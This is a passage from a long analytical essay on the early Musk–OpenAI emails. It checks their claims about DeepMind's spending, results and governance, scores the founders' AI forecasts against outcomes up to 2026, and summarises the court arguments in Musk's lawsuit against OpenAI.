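| December, in reply to Altman | OpenAI as a counterweight | "will only get further behind" | None stated |

The only forecast for OpenAI in the published messages from February is "little chance". Musk may have said zero aloud, and his subject line in December, "I feel I should reiterate", suggests he had said something similar before. He could have been referring to the meeting he had proposed for the 19th, if it took place. OpenAI may instead have been paraphrasing his email of 31 January, since "certain failure" means a zero chance of success.

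Like the December email, January's forecast had a condition. OpenAI's summary leaves the condition out and replaces "relevant" with "success". This makes Musk seem to have given up on the laboratory as he left, so that anything OpenAI achieved afterwards would prove him wrong. When the condition is included, he was telling the others what they had to change. OpenAI did publish the December email with the condition, in its posts of March and December 2024. But The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of court documents, lists the email without the condition, under the heading "The probability of OpenAI being relevant is 0%".

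## What DeepMind was in these years, and how its people answer

In January 2018, Karpathy gave Musk an estimate of how much DeepMind spent. Anyone could have looked up part of that spending, because DeepMind, though owned by Google, was still a registered British company, and British companies above a certain size have to file accounts. DeepMind had filed its accounts for 2016 four months before Karpathy's estimate.

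### What DeepMind spent

Karpathy put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million and guessed that they might have reached half a billion a year by the time he wrote. Business Insider reports totals of £164 million for 2016 and £333.8 million for 2017. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reports a 2018 loss of £470.2 million on revenue of £102.8 million, so DeepMind must have spent around £570 million that year.

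| Year | Revenue | Staff costs | Total expenses | In dollars | Karpathy's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40 million | £105 million | £164 million | $213 million | $250 million |
| 2017 | £54 million | £200 million | £334 million | $433 million | None |
| 2018 | £103 million | £398 million | About £570 million | About $700 million | $500 million a year, as of January |

Karpathy's figure for 2016 was about 17% too high. His figure for January 2018 falls between the totals for 2017 and 2018, as it should.

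He had also said that the $250 million didn't include computing power, but the accounts did include some. According to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017), DeepMind's costs included a £41.1 million "management service fee", which covered property and the running of its computer systems. Without that fee, DeepMind spent about $160 million, so Karpathy's figure was more than 50% too high. But companies in the same group can largely decide what to charge one another, so the fee may not reflect what Google's machines cost.

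All of DeepMind's revenue in 2016 came from other parts of Alphabet, so Alphabet was in effect paying the whole $213 million bill. It could easily afford this, which was about 1% of its profit. By the end of 2018 DeepMind also had more than £1 billion of debt due within a year, and an independent laboratory with those accounts would have been close to collapse.

DeepMind's staff costs were £44.2 million in 2015 and roughly doubled every year, reaching nine times that amount in 2018. This supports Musk's complaint of December 2016 that DeepMind was "moving very fast", at least in hiring. In 2017 DeepMind spent 13 times as much as OpenAI took in. Even so, its 2018 budget was well short of the "billions per year" that Musk said OpenAI needed.

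Karpathy was much further off when he told Musk that Google owned "about a third of all research". The conference whose papers he had charted that afternoon received more than 900 submissions, of which 83, or about 9%, were Google's.

The accounts don't list chips, so they can't confirm Sutskever's estimates of July 2017, but DeepMind's papers give figures for some systems. According to the first AlphaGo paper, which Sutskever co-wrote, DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs and used 176 to play against Fan Hui. Sutskever thought DeepMind had rented far more for AlphaGo, 5,000 GPUs, though he may have been counting later versions and failed experiments. For AlphaZero, in late 2017, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so 5,000 chips for one project was plausible by then. The papers can't confirm his most important figure,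 the 100,000 GPUs he estimated Google Brain had.

### What each laboratory had built

On 31 January 2018 Brockman listed the field's recent achievements for Musk and concluded, "We benchmark well on this axis." By "we" he meant OpenAI. The main results of the two laboratories up to the end of that year were these:

| Year | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score | Founded in December |
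| 2016 | AlphaGo; WaveNet, which generates speech | Gym and Universe, toolkits for testing learning programs |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero; AlphaZero | Proximal policy optimisation; the one-on-one Dota player |
| 2018 | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | GPT, a language model; a five-player Dota team; a robot hand that turns a block |

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. It started from random moves, played against itself for three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish by giving it a fixed minute for each move. DeepMind responded with a larger, fairer match, which AlphaZero also won.

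WaveNet and AlphaFold matter more for judging Musk's fears, because they show DeepMind succeeding outside games. WaveNet generates speech one tiny slice at a time, with thousands of slices for each second of audio, and Google was using it in its voice assistant by late 2017. In 2018 AlphaFold won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins before they were published, making the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest. Hassabis had been planning this for some time. According to The Wire's review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind, he declared in Seoul after AlphaGo's victory that protein folding was within reach. The first AlphaFold was still often wrong. Its successor solved the problem in 2020, according to the introduction to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

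OpenAI had nothing as impressive by the time of Brockman's email. He credited breakthroughs to people who had since joined OpenAI. One of these, the image classifier AlexNet, dated from 2012, just outside the five years he said he was covering. He also counted AlphaZero as DeepMind's only "major demonstration", though AlphaGo had surprised the world nearly two years earlier.

Brockman had asked Musk to rate OpenAI's execution "relative to resources", and by that measure Brockman had a decent case. With about a thirteenth of DeepMind's budget, OpenAI had produced a famous demonstration and an algorithm that DeepMind itself used. But Musk was worried about who would get to AGI first, and that depended on total progress rather than progress per dollar.

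OpenAI was also slower than its leaders expected. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube in simulation and that a physical hand would do so in September. In December 2018 Altman still listed this as a future demonstration. OpenAI's five-player Dota team lost to two professional teams at the game's championship in August 2018.

GPT, which OpenAI released that June, attracted less attention than Dota. It learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and could then, with a little more training, answer questions or compare sentences. Although Karpathy had worried that OpenAI's papers were helping Google for free, OpenAI built GPT on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

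Hassabis's circle looked down on OpenAI for relying on engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence", according to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. Mallaby contrasts this with OpenAI's respect for engineers, which Sutskever loved. DeepMind seems to have underestimated OpenAI, while OpenAI's founders may have overestimated DeepMind, as Musk advised them to.

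### Who would have controlled DeepMind's AGI

Musk had some basis for accusing DeepMind of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Mallaby, Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for a world with one supreme decision-maker, but Hassabis seems to have meant a single project with no competitors. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence carefully. Mallaby is a fairly good source for this, since he talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

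A single team building AGI would not necessarily lead to a single mind ruling the world, because the team could hand over what it built. But whoever controlled the team could refuse. Altman's plan had the same problem, since he too had started from the idea of a Manhattan Project.

Musk's other evidence was poor. Mallaby writes that Musk denounced Hassabis as an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

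Before Google bought DeepMind, its founders tried to settle who would control any AGI. They obtained a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, for which the main source is Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. According to 9to5Google's summary, the agreement kept Google from taking unilateral control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI "whenever it may be created". Altman proposed a similar arrangement in June 2015, in which a foundation would own the technology and five people would settle the unclear cases.

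Futurism drew a less comforting conclusion from the same article, that AGI might remain in the hands of Hassabis and his team. A board independent of Google isn't necessarily independent of Hassabis. That depends on who appoints its members and whether they would overrule him, and DeepMind wouldn't say who they were. So the agreement was a reasonable answer to Musk's fear of Larry Page but only partly addressed his fear of Hassabis.

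It also didn't work for long. In an interview with Executive Functions, Mallaby says that Hassabis secretly fought Google's leadership for an independent safety board between 2016 and 2019, in an effort known as Project Mario. This suggests that the first board wasn't doing its job. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, was the leader there keenest to press Google on this, according to the LessWrong review. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. DeepMind's managers argued that no single corporation should control powerful AI, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

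That was almost exactly the argument for founding OpenAI. When Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in September 2017 that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship, Hassabis was trying to take AGI out of Google's control. They may not have known this, because the negotiations were private. Independence might also have increased Hassabis's own power, but he was asking for outside oversight too, which would be odd if he wanted sole control.

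Google ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google also did not keep to another condition of the sale, the ban on military use. By 2026 it had agreed to let the American defence department use its AI models.

OpenAI's founders were therefore closer to the truth about Google than about Hassabis. They feared that one company would end up controlling whatever DeepMind built, and the safeguards meant to prevent that did not work. Hassabis never had anything like a dictator's formal power, because he answered to Google throughout. In August 2026 he gave up running the laboratory to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He told staff he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". His successor as head of the laboratory,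 Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

DeepMind had trouble with more ordinary oversight too. In 2017 it was criticised for unlawfully holding British patients' medical records, but it was not fined. Quartz thought this was the most likely reason DeepMind's legal fees had more than quadrupled the year before. DeepMind had set up an independent panel to review its health work. The Wire lists that panel among the failed attempts to govern AI that Mallaby describes, along with OpenAI's nonprofit board and Hassabis's hope for an international institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together.

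In recent years Hassabis has talked about shared control of AI rather than control by a single team. He told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules only work if most nations agree to them. Fortune (2026) quoted him in April as saying "We're only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. He wanted more international cooperation, though he thought geopolitics made it very hard. In July he called for an American standards body for advanced AI (Deutscher, 2026).

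These positions suit a company that is no longer clearly ahead, just as Hassabis's 2016 warning to Musk about open-sourcing suited one that was. That doesn't make them insincere, and one team could no longer build AGI in seclusion once several companies were close to the front. But that competition also means Hassabis has not had to show what he would do with the kind of lead the founders imagined.

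### The Partnership on AI

Brockman's remark to Musk in January 2018, that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder", is easier to check.

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind announced the Partnership in New York on 28 September 2016 to agree on good practice and help the public understand AI. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* traces it to conversations among the companies' researchers over "the past year or so", and says informal discussions of a new nonprofit began in 2016. The first conversations may therefore have come before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, but the plan for an organisation came after it. The dates don't rule out that OpenAI prompted the idea.

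Hassabis's part in it is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, named Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as co-chairs. The photograph of four founders in the laboratory's own announcement (DeepMind, 2016) shows the same two with Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Hassabis may have encouraged Suleyman, but four large competitors of Google had no obvious reason to join a scheme to embarrass a nonprofit with 50 employees.

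The organisers also invited OpenAI to join the Partnership. According to a launch report carried by techyes, they had already begun talking to OpenAI, and in January 2017 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, joined the Partnership's board. A year later Brockman was still describing the Partnership as DeepMind's attempt to upstage OpenAI.

His irritation is understandable. He had wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group that worked with everyone, and within ten months of its launch the biggest companies had set up their own. The Partnership took some of the attention OpenAI had hoped for, but Brockman gave no evidence that the companies created it for that reason. He evidently respected the Partnership, since he thought its head would bring OpenAI "a lot of outside credibility".

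### "Absolute rubbish"

Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had spent about a decade at DeepMind and reported directly to Hassabis, gave the bluntest answer from its side. In November 2024, a few days after Musk's lawyers released a batch of emails, he posted that "Most of what is said about DeepMind in these letters is absolute rubbish." The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reproduces his statement. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "simply scientists" who wanted to understand intelligence and do good with it.

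De Freitas had since moved to Microsoft AI, so he no longer had to please Hassabis, and his new employer was OpenAI's most important partner. But he was also defending ten years of his own work. He didn't say which statements he meant, though he was probably thinking of the talk of dictatorship and of one mind ruling the world. Karpathy's estimate of DeepMind's spending wasn't rubbish, and neither was Musk's view that DeepMind was making "major progress".

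Even there, "simply scientists" is too modest. Mallaby told Executive Functions that Hassabis met Shane Legg, his future co-founder, at a lecture where Legg predicted that by about 2030 AI might be cleverer than people and begin to threaten them. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis also identifies strongly with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel whose decisions settle a war between humanity and an alien species. People who start a company with those beliefs expect to have a lot of power over the future, whatever they intend to do with it. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever objected to a structure in which Musk could choose to become a dictator, whatever he intended at the time. The same objection applies to DeepMind, however good its staff's intentions are.

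The record better supports de Freitas's second complaint. He wrote that DeepMind had let Musk and the others into its laboratories and that "they abused our openness". By Mallaby's account, Hassabis feels the same. He was angry that Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, had come to the August 2015 meeting of DeepMind's ethics board as trusted guests, heard its plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". His email of January 2016 was polite, though he wrote it three weeks after learning that a member of his safety board was funding a competitor.

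Musk had agreed to Altman's plan for the competitor in June 2015, so he already had a conflict of interest when he hosted DeepMind's board. None of the founders' published emails from that autumn shows him passing on what he heard there, so the claim that he used DeepMind's plans rests on Hassabis's suspicion.

In 2017 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Brockman told Musk that their ability to leave would stop protecting anyone once the company mattered more than the people in it. On this point, De Freitas thought Sutskever had been prophetic. He wrote on X, which Musk owns, that researchers had supplied the ideas and the code, and that the only power they had left was to protest in apps owned by the same billionaires.

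## 2019–2026: how the founders' forecasts turned out

Between 2016 and 2018, Musk, Sutskever, Brockman and Karpathy made at least eighteen forecasts that can be checked against later events. About half come from Sutskever's email of 12 July 2017 on "The business of building AGI".

| Author | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | February 2016 | DeepMind's chance of building "a deep mind" likely passes 10%, perhaps not 50% | February 2018 to February 2019 | Not built |
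| Sutskever | July 2017 | OpenAI "completely" solves adversarial examples | August 2017 | Not yet |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | 2019 |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not yet |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | AI proves a long-open theorem | July 2020 | 2026 |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | AIs consistently win programming contests | July 2020 | 2025 at the earliest |
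| Sutskever | July 2017 | Convincing chatbots exist | July 2020 | 2022 |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | No chatbot passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Right; one passed in 2025 |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | AI hardware gets ten times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | Wrong; about eight times in five years |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | Researchers find the algorithm for AGI | 2023 to 2025 | Not by then |
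| Sutskever | July 2017 | AGI needs less than $10 billion of hardware | None | Open, but looks far too low |
| Brockman | January 2018 | OpenAI solves safety "at least in broad strokes" | January 2021 | Not yet |
| Karpathy | January 2018 | Only Tesla could reach "sustainable Google-scale capital" | January 2028 | Wrong about the sums; "sustainable" still open |
| Musk | January 2018 | "Certain failure" for OpenAI without dramatic action | None | Untested, because OpenAI changed |
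| Musk | February 2018 | Tesla has a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google | None | Not so far |
| Musk | December 2018 | 0% chance of relevance without a dramatic change | None | Untested, because OpenAI changed |
| Musk | December 2018 | OpenAI needs "billions per year immediately" | 2019 | Right about the sums, wrong about the timing |
| Musk | December 2018 | OpenAI "will only get further behind" | None | Wrong by 2022 |

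### Sutskever's three years

Sutskever expected four advances by July 2020, and none arrived on time. His chatbot forecast came closest, and could generously be counted as correct, because GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, could write convincing paragraphs. But ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the chatbot that convinced the public. "There have been chatbots before. But not like this," Fortune wrote. Sutskever was right that nothing would pass the Turing test by 2020. In 2025, researchers in San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations.

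An OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest in September 2025. The best human team solved eleven and Google's system solved ten. One contest isn't enough to count as winning "consistently", so 2025 is the earliest year in which the forecast could be said to have come true.

The theorem forecast is harder to date because a conventional program settled the Robbins conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra, in 1996. Sutskever presumably meant systems that learn, which did not do this until 2026. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview published in October, describes OpenAI's experiments in "proving complex math problems like Navier-Stokes", the equations of fluid flow.

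Robotics was Sutskever's worst miss of the four. OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019, two years late, but it succeeded only about one time in five from the hardest scrambles. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021. Sutskever had also promised Musk that OpenAI would solve the problem of adversarial examples within seven weeks, but researchers can still make them. These are inputs, such as photographs, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misread them.

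Sutskever expected hardware to become ten times faster each year, which would have made it 10,000 to 100,000 times faster by 2022. Nvidia's best chip of 2022 was about eight times as fast as its best chip of 2017 at the arithmetic most used for training. Laboratories got the computing power he was counting on much later, mainly by buying more chips.

This also undermines his estimate that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware, since he expected each dollar to buy vastly more computing. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres, over 66 times his figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of that capacity will serve customers rather than train models, and OpenAI hasn't yet bought most of it. Nobody can judge the estimate conclusively until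 someone builds AGI, but few people at the leading laboratories would now defend it.

He also wrongly expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI through self-play. OpenAI's big advance came from training networks to predict text, in a field where he had told Musk in 2016 that researchers were doing "pretty badly". Learning by trial and error became important again in models from 2024 onward, but mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check rather than in contests between agents.

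Still, Sutskever's main idea held up well. He had written that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware. Three of the four advances he forecast came as the hardware grew, though two to six years later than he predicted.

Brockman's forecast about safety has held up less well. In the Cheeky Pint interview, nearly nine years after Brockman made the forecast, Altman treats keeping a superhuman model inside a sealed-off computer as an unsolved problem.

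### Whether OpenAI met Musk's condition

In December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI no chance of relevance without a dramatic change in "execution and resources". OpenAI began that change in March 2019, when it announced a capped-profit company that limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. In the draft announcement in *OpenAI Email Archives*, OpenAI forecast that it would need "many billions of dollars" and admitted that it hadn't been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

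Fortune (2019) reported that a nonprofit struggled to keep up because many of the corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for computers. In October, Altman stressed that Microsoft's $1 billion was "cash" rather than credits for its Azure cloud service (Fortune, 2019). Brockman added that OpenAI would run its projects "exclusively" on Azure, so much of the cash would return to Microsoft.

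Microsoft's billion dollars equaled the first-year budget that, by OpenAI's account, Musk had offered if the laboratory joined Tesla. If that sum would have transformed OpenAI's prospects at Tesla, it is hard to deny that it was a dramatic change when it came from Microsoft. OpenAI also changed its execution. After beating the reigning world champions at Dota in April 2019, with a restricted choice of characters, it wound down its work on the game and put more and more effort into language models.

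OpenAI met the condition, probably by the end of 2019, so neither the 0% forecast nor the equally conditional "certain failure" forecast of January 2018 was ever tested. Musk's defenders can fairly object when people claim that OpenAI's success refuted either one.

Musk's demand for "billions per year immediately" was stricter, and OpenAI did not meet it. Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021, bringing its total for 2019 to 2022 to $3 billion, or an average of $750 million a year. Yet by the end of that period OpenAI had released GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It first raised many billions in a single year in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more, two months after ChatGPT appeared. Musk had treated the money as something OpenAI needed before it could matter, but a smaller sum was enough to produce results that attracted larger investments. Sutskever had predicted roughly this in 2017, when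 he wrote that funding needs would grow "lockstep" with results.

Musk was right about how much money OpenAI would need, and his forecast may even have been too low. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists rounds of $6.6 billion in October 2024, $40 billion in March 2025 and $122 billion in March 2026. According to Deutscher, investors wired another $11 billion on 6 November 2026 as part of a round valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. That instalment was nearly 300 times Musk's total donations.

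### "Hold a candle to DeepMind"

By October 2020, Altman had come to share Musk's view of the cost. Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk had just complained on social media that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman texted him to explain that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, which he thought Microsoft could supply "with the least compromise". The Verge lists the exchange as Exhibit 105. Musk had used the same phrase in February 2018, when he called Tesla the only path that could hope to "hold a candle to Google".

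In the same text Altman wrote that OpenAI would keep offering everyone access to "the most powerful language model in existence". GeekWire likewise called GPT-3 the largest language model in the world. Altman therefore believed that OpenAI was ahead in language but had no hope of matching DeepMind with the money it had. The two beliefs are compatible if he expected DeepMind to copy the method using Google's computers, as Karpathy had warned. But he was also defending an unpopular deal to Musk, who had just attacked it, and the deal looked better if OpenAI's need sounded desperate. Musk didn't dispute the sum. He replied that it was a mistake to be, or appear to be, hypocritical, and added, "At least change the name."

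In January 2018, Karpathy couldn't see anything except Tesla that might reach "sustainable" capital on Google's scale within a decade. He described Google as "an 800B company". OpenAI passed that valuation in a little over eight years, though Alphabet was by then worth several times as much. Of the $122 billion OpenAI raised, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Karpathy had considered Amazon and rejected it because of "incompatible company DNA". He could still be right that OpenAI's funding won't be sustainable by January 2028, since $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, and OpenAI still spends more than it earns.

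Tesla did become rich enough to justify some of his confidence. Its market value passed $600 billion by the end of 2020, even though it didn't have the working self-driving system that Karpathy had expected to bring in the money. But it has not become a counterweight to Google in general AI. When Musk decided to compete with the leading AI labs in 2023, he started a separate company, xAI. He still posted in March 2026 that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI".

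### Only further behind

Musk's prediction that OpenAI would "only get further behind" looked reasonable for a while. In 2019 DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II reached the top league of human players, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 solved the problem of predicting protein structures. OpenAI had nothing comparable in science. GPT-3 was the first clear sign that OpenAI was catching up in at least one field.

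ChatGPT made OpenAI relevant by the end of 2022, four years after Musk's email, if relevance means producing results that DeepMind had to respond to. The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI.

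In late 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both among the leading laboratories, and neither is clearly ahead overall. OpenAI's strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's is Gemini 4. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a related specialised model, on 5 November, and Deutscher reports that the company's engineers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. A team of AI agents produced the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, under a mathematician's guidance (Radar Digital, December 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*).

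Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, may be ahead of both OpenAI and Google. Musk wrote in July that it is "obviously currently the leader in AI" and that he had been "clearly wrong" about it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). None of the founders' published forecasts allowed for a third laboratory overtaking both.

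Musk's worry about resources still applies. Google pays for Gemini out of profits of more than $100 billion a year, while OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors. If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI could still fall behind in the way he described, though many years later than he expected.

### What one outcome can prove

DeepMind didn't build a general mind by February 2019, but that alone doesn't make Musk's 2016 estimate wrong, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten, and one with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time.

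Suppose Musk meant about 30%, and a sceptic had said 1%. Musk's figure implied a 70% chance of what happened, and the sceptic's implied 99%. Someone who had trusted the two equally in 2016 should by 2019 have favoured the sceptic by only 99 to 70, or about 59% to 41%.

How far DeepMind fell short is better evidence. Its best general program in early 2019 played three board games, and DeepMind had to train it separately for each. Most of the problems Sutskever listed in his reply to Musk were still open. Musk's 10% was therefore probably too high, though it might look sensible in hindsight if DeepMind had been one idea away. His habit of deliberately overestimating competitors would explain why he set it too high.

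Surprising successes count for much more. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 30%, and it happens, the evidence favours the second forecast by 30 to 1. OpenAI's rise would be strong evidence against anyone who had thought its overall chance was close to nothing. It is little evidence either way on Musk's conditional 0%, but a single counterexample refutes a flat prediction such as "will only get further behind".

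The usual way to judge a forecaster is to check whether, across many forecasts, events given a 10% chance, for example, happen about a tenth of the time. The founders made too few forecasts for that, and many of their forecasts depend on one another. Most of Sutskever's many failures, for instance, follow from one mistaken assumption about chips.

### The counterweight as another racer

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that he had created OpenAI as "essentially a counterweight to Google", which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He said that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said every path seemed to lead to acceleration, so one could either be sad about it "or join the club".

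Musk may not have intended OpenAI to speed up AI development, but he could have foreseen that it would. Hassabis warned him within a month of OpenAI's launch that its approach might increase the danger. Musk himself complained for years that OpenAI lacked urgency and told it to spend billions per year or give up, and following that advice was bound to speed up development.

There is good evidence that OpenAI became a competitor much like the others. In an October 2022 email that came out through the lawsuit, quoted in Willison (2026), Altman wrote to the board about releasing a free model that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The founders had wanted in 2015 to share AI so that no one company would dominate it, but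 by 2022 Altman saw sharing as a way to keep newcomers out. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes the founding principles of both OpenAI and Anthropic as giving way to an arms race for market share.

The two "code reds" support the same conclusion, since each company sped up because of the other. Google had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT. It was slow to offer them to the public, partly because it worried about what they might say, but OpenAI's success led it to drop that caution.

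However, OpenAI did become the counterweight to Google that its founders wanted. Google has rivals at the frontier of AI, and no single company can now decide how the world gets the technology. If Larry Page was as indifferent to human survival as Musk says, that matters a good deal. It is also uncertain how much OpenAI sped up AI development. Google had published the transformer design behind GPT, and some other company would probably have scaled it up, perhaps a year or several years later.

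The founders' aims of balancing Google and not speeding up AI always conflicted. An OpenAI strong enough to balance Google would have joined the race, while a weak one would have put no pressure on Google to hurry. An agreement between the laboratories to slow down together might have been the only way to achieve both aims, and none of the founders' published messages proposes one to Google.

Musk now favours something similar. In the same interview, he endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a regulator run jointly by government and industry. He also suggested giving the leading companies a week or two to examine each other's models before release, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he would prefer the companies to do these reviews rather than the government. Each company would then depend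 on its closest competitors to say honestly whether its model was dangerous, even though every week of delay would help them catch up.

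## What the two sides made of the emails in court, 2024–2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. He argued that his early donations, about $38 million, had created a charitable trust, so OpenAI could use the money only for the purpose he gave it for. He claimed that Altman and Brockman broke the trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the laboratory into a business, and that Microsoft helped them.

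Before trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for racketeering, and let OpenAI proceed with counterclaims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In January 2026 she sent the charitable trust claim to trial, though she thought the evidence was unclear. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she wrote that Musk claimed to have made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

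She then split the trial into a liability phase and a possible remedies phase, as Daily Journal reported in *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, and gave the jury only an advisory role. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the company's 2025 conversion undone, and as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit.

### A purpose and two terms

*Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* reports that Musk's lawyers tried to show what the charity was for by citing the founders' old messages about the need for a public-spirited counterweight to DeepMind. The founders had written many such messages, starting with Altman's first email in May 2015, in which he said he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first.

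These messages are good evidence of why Musk gave the money, but much weaker evidence of the two terms. A company with shareholders can also be a counterweight to Google, and by December 2016 Musk was citing DeepMind's speed as a reason to doubt the nonprofit. He had also answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needn't share its science. By tying the charity more closely to DeepMind, his lawyers made it easier for OpenAI to reply that Musk himself had thought a charity might be the wrong structure.

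Musk testified that he had deliberately chosen a nonprofit but wouldn't have objected to a minor profit-making arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", Quartz (2026) reports. This more flexible position fits the emails better than "no for-profit", but it makes the promise hard to define, because someone has to decide when the profit-making arm has grown too big. It also doesn't fit the company he negotiated for in September 2017. He would have owned 51.20% of it, and he said only that the nonprofit should "still exist in some form".

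OpenAI used the same rivalry to argue that Musk had known the laboratory needed billions, had accepted a for-profit, and had left because the others wouldn't let him control it. In its 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI accused him of building a competitor to seize the technological lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". At the trial, its lawyer William Savitt promised the jury "a tale of two Elons", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*.

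This argument also has a gap, because someone can believe that competing with Google costs billions without agreeing that a charity may become a business to raise them. Musk had agreed to a for-profit that he would run, and Brockman wrote in his journal that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". But OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that nobody had produced evidence of any restriction on Musk's donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). If she was right, OpenAI didn't need Musk's consent, and the emails about a for-profit mattered mainly because they made him less believable.

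### Three emails, two readings

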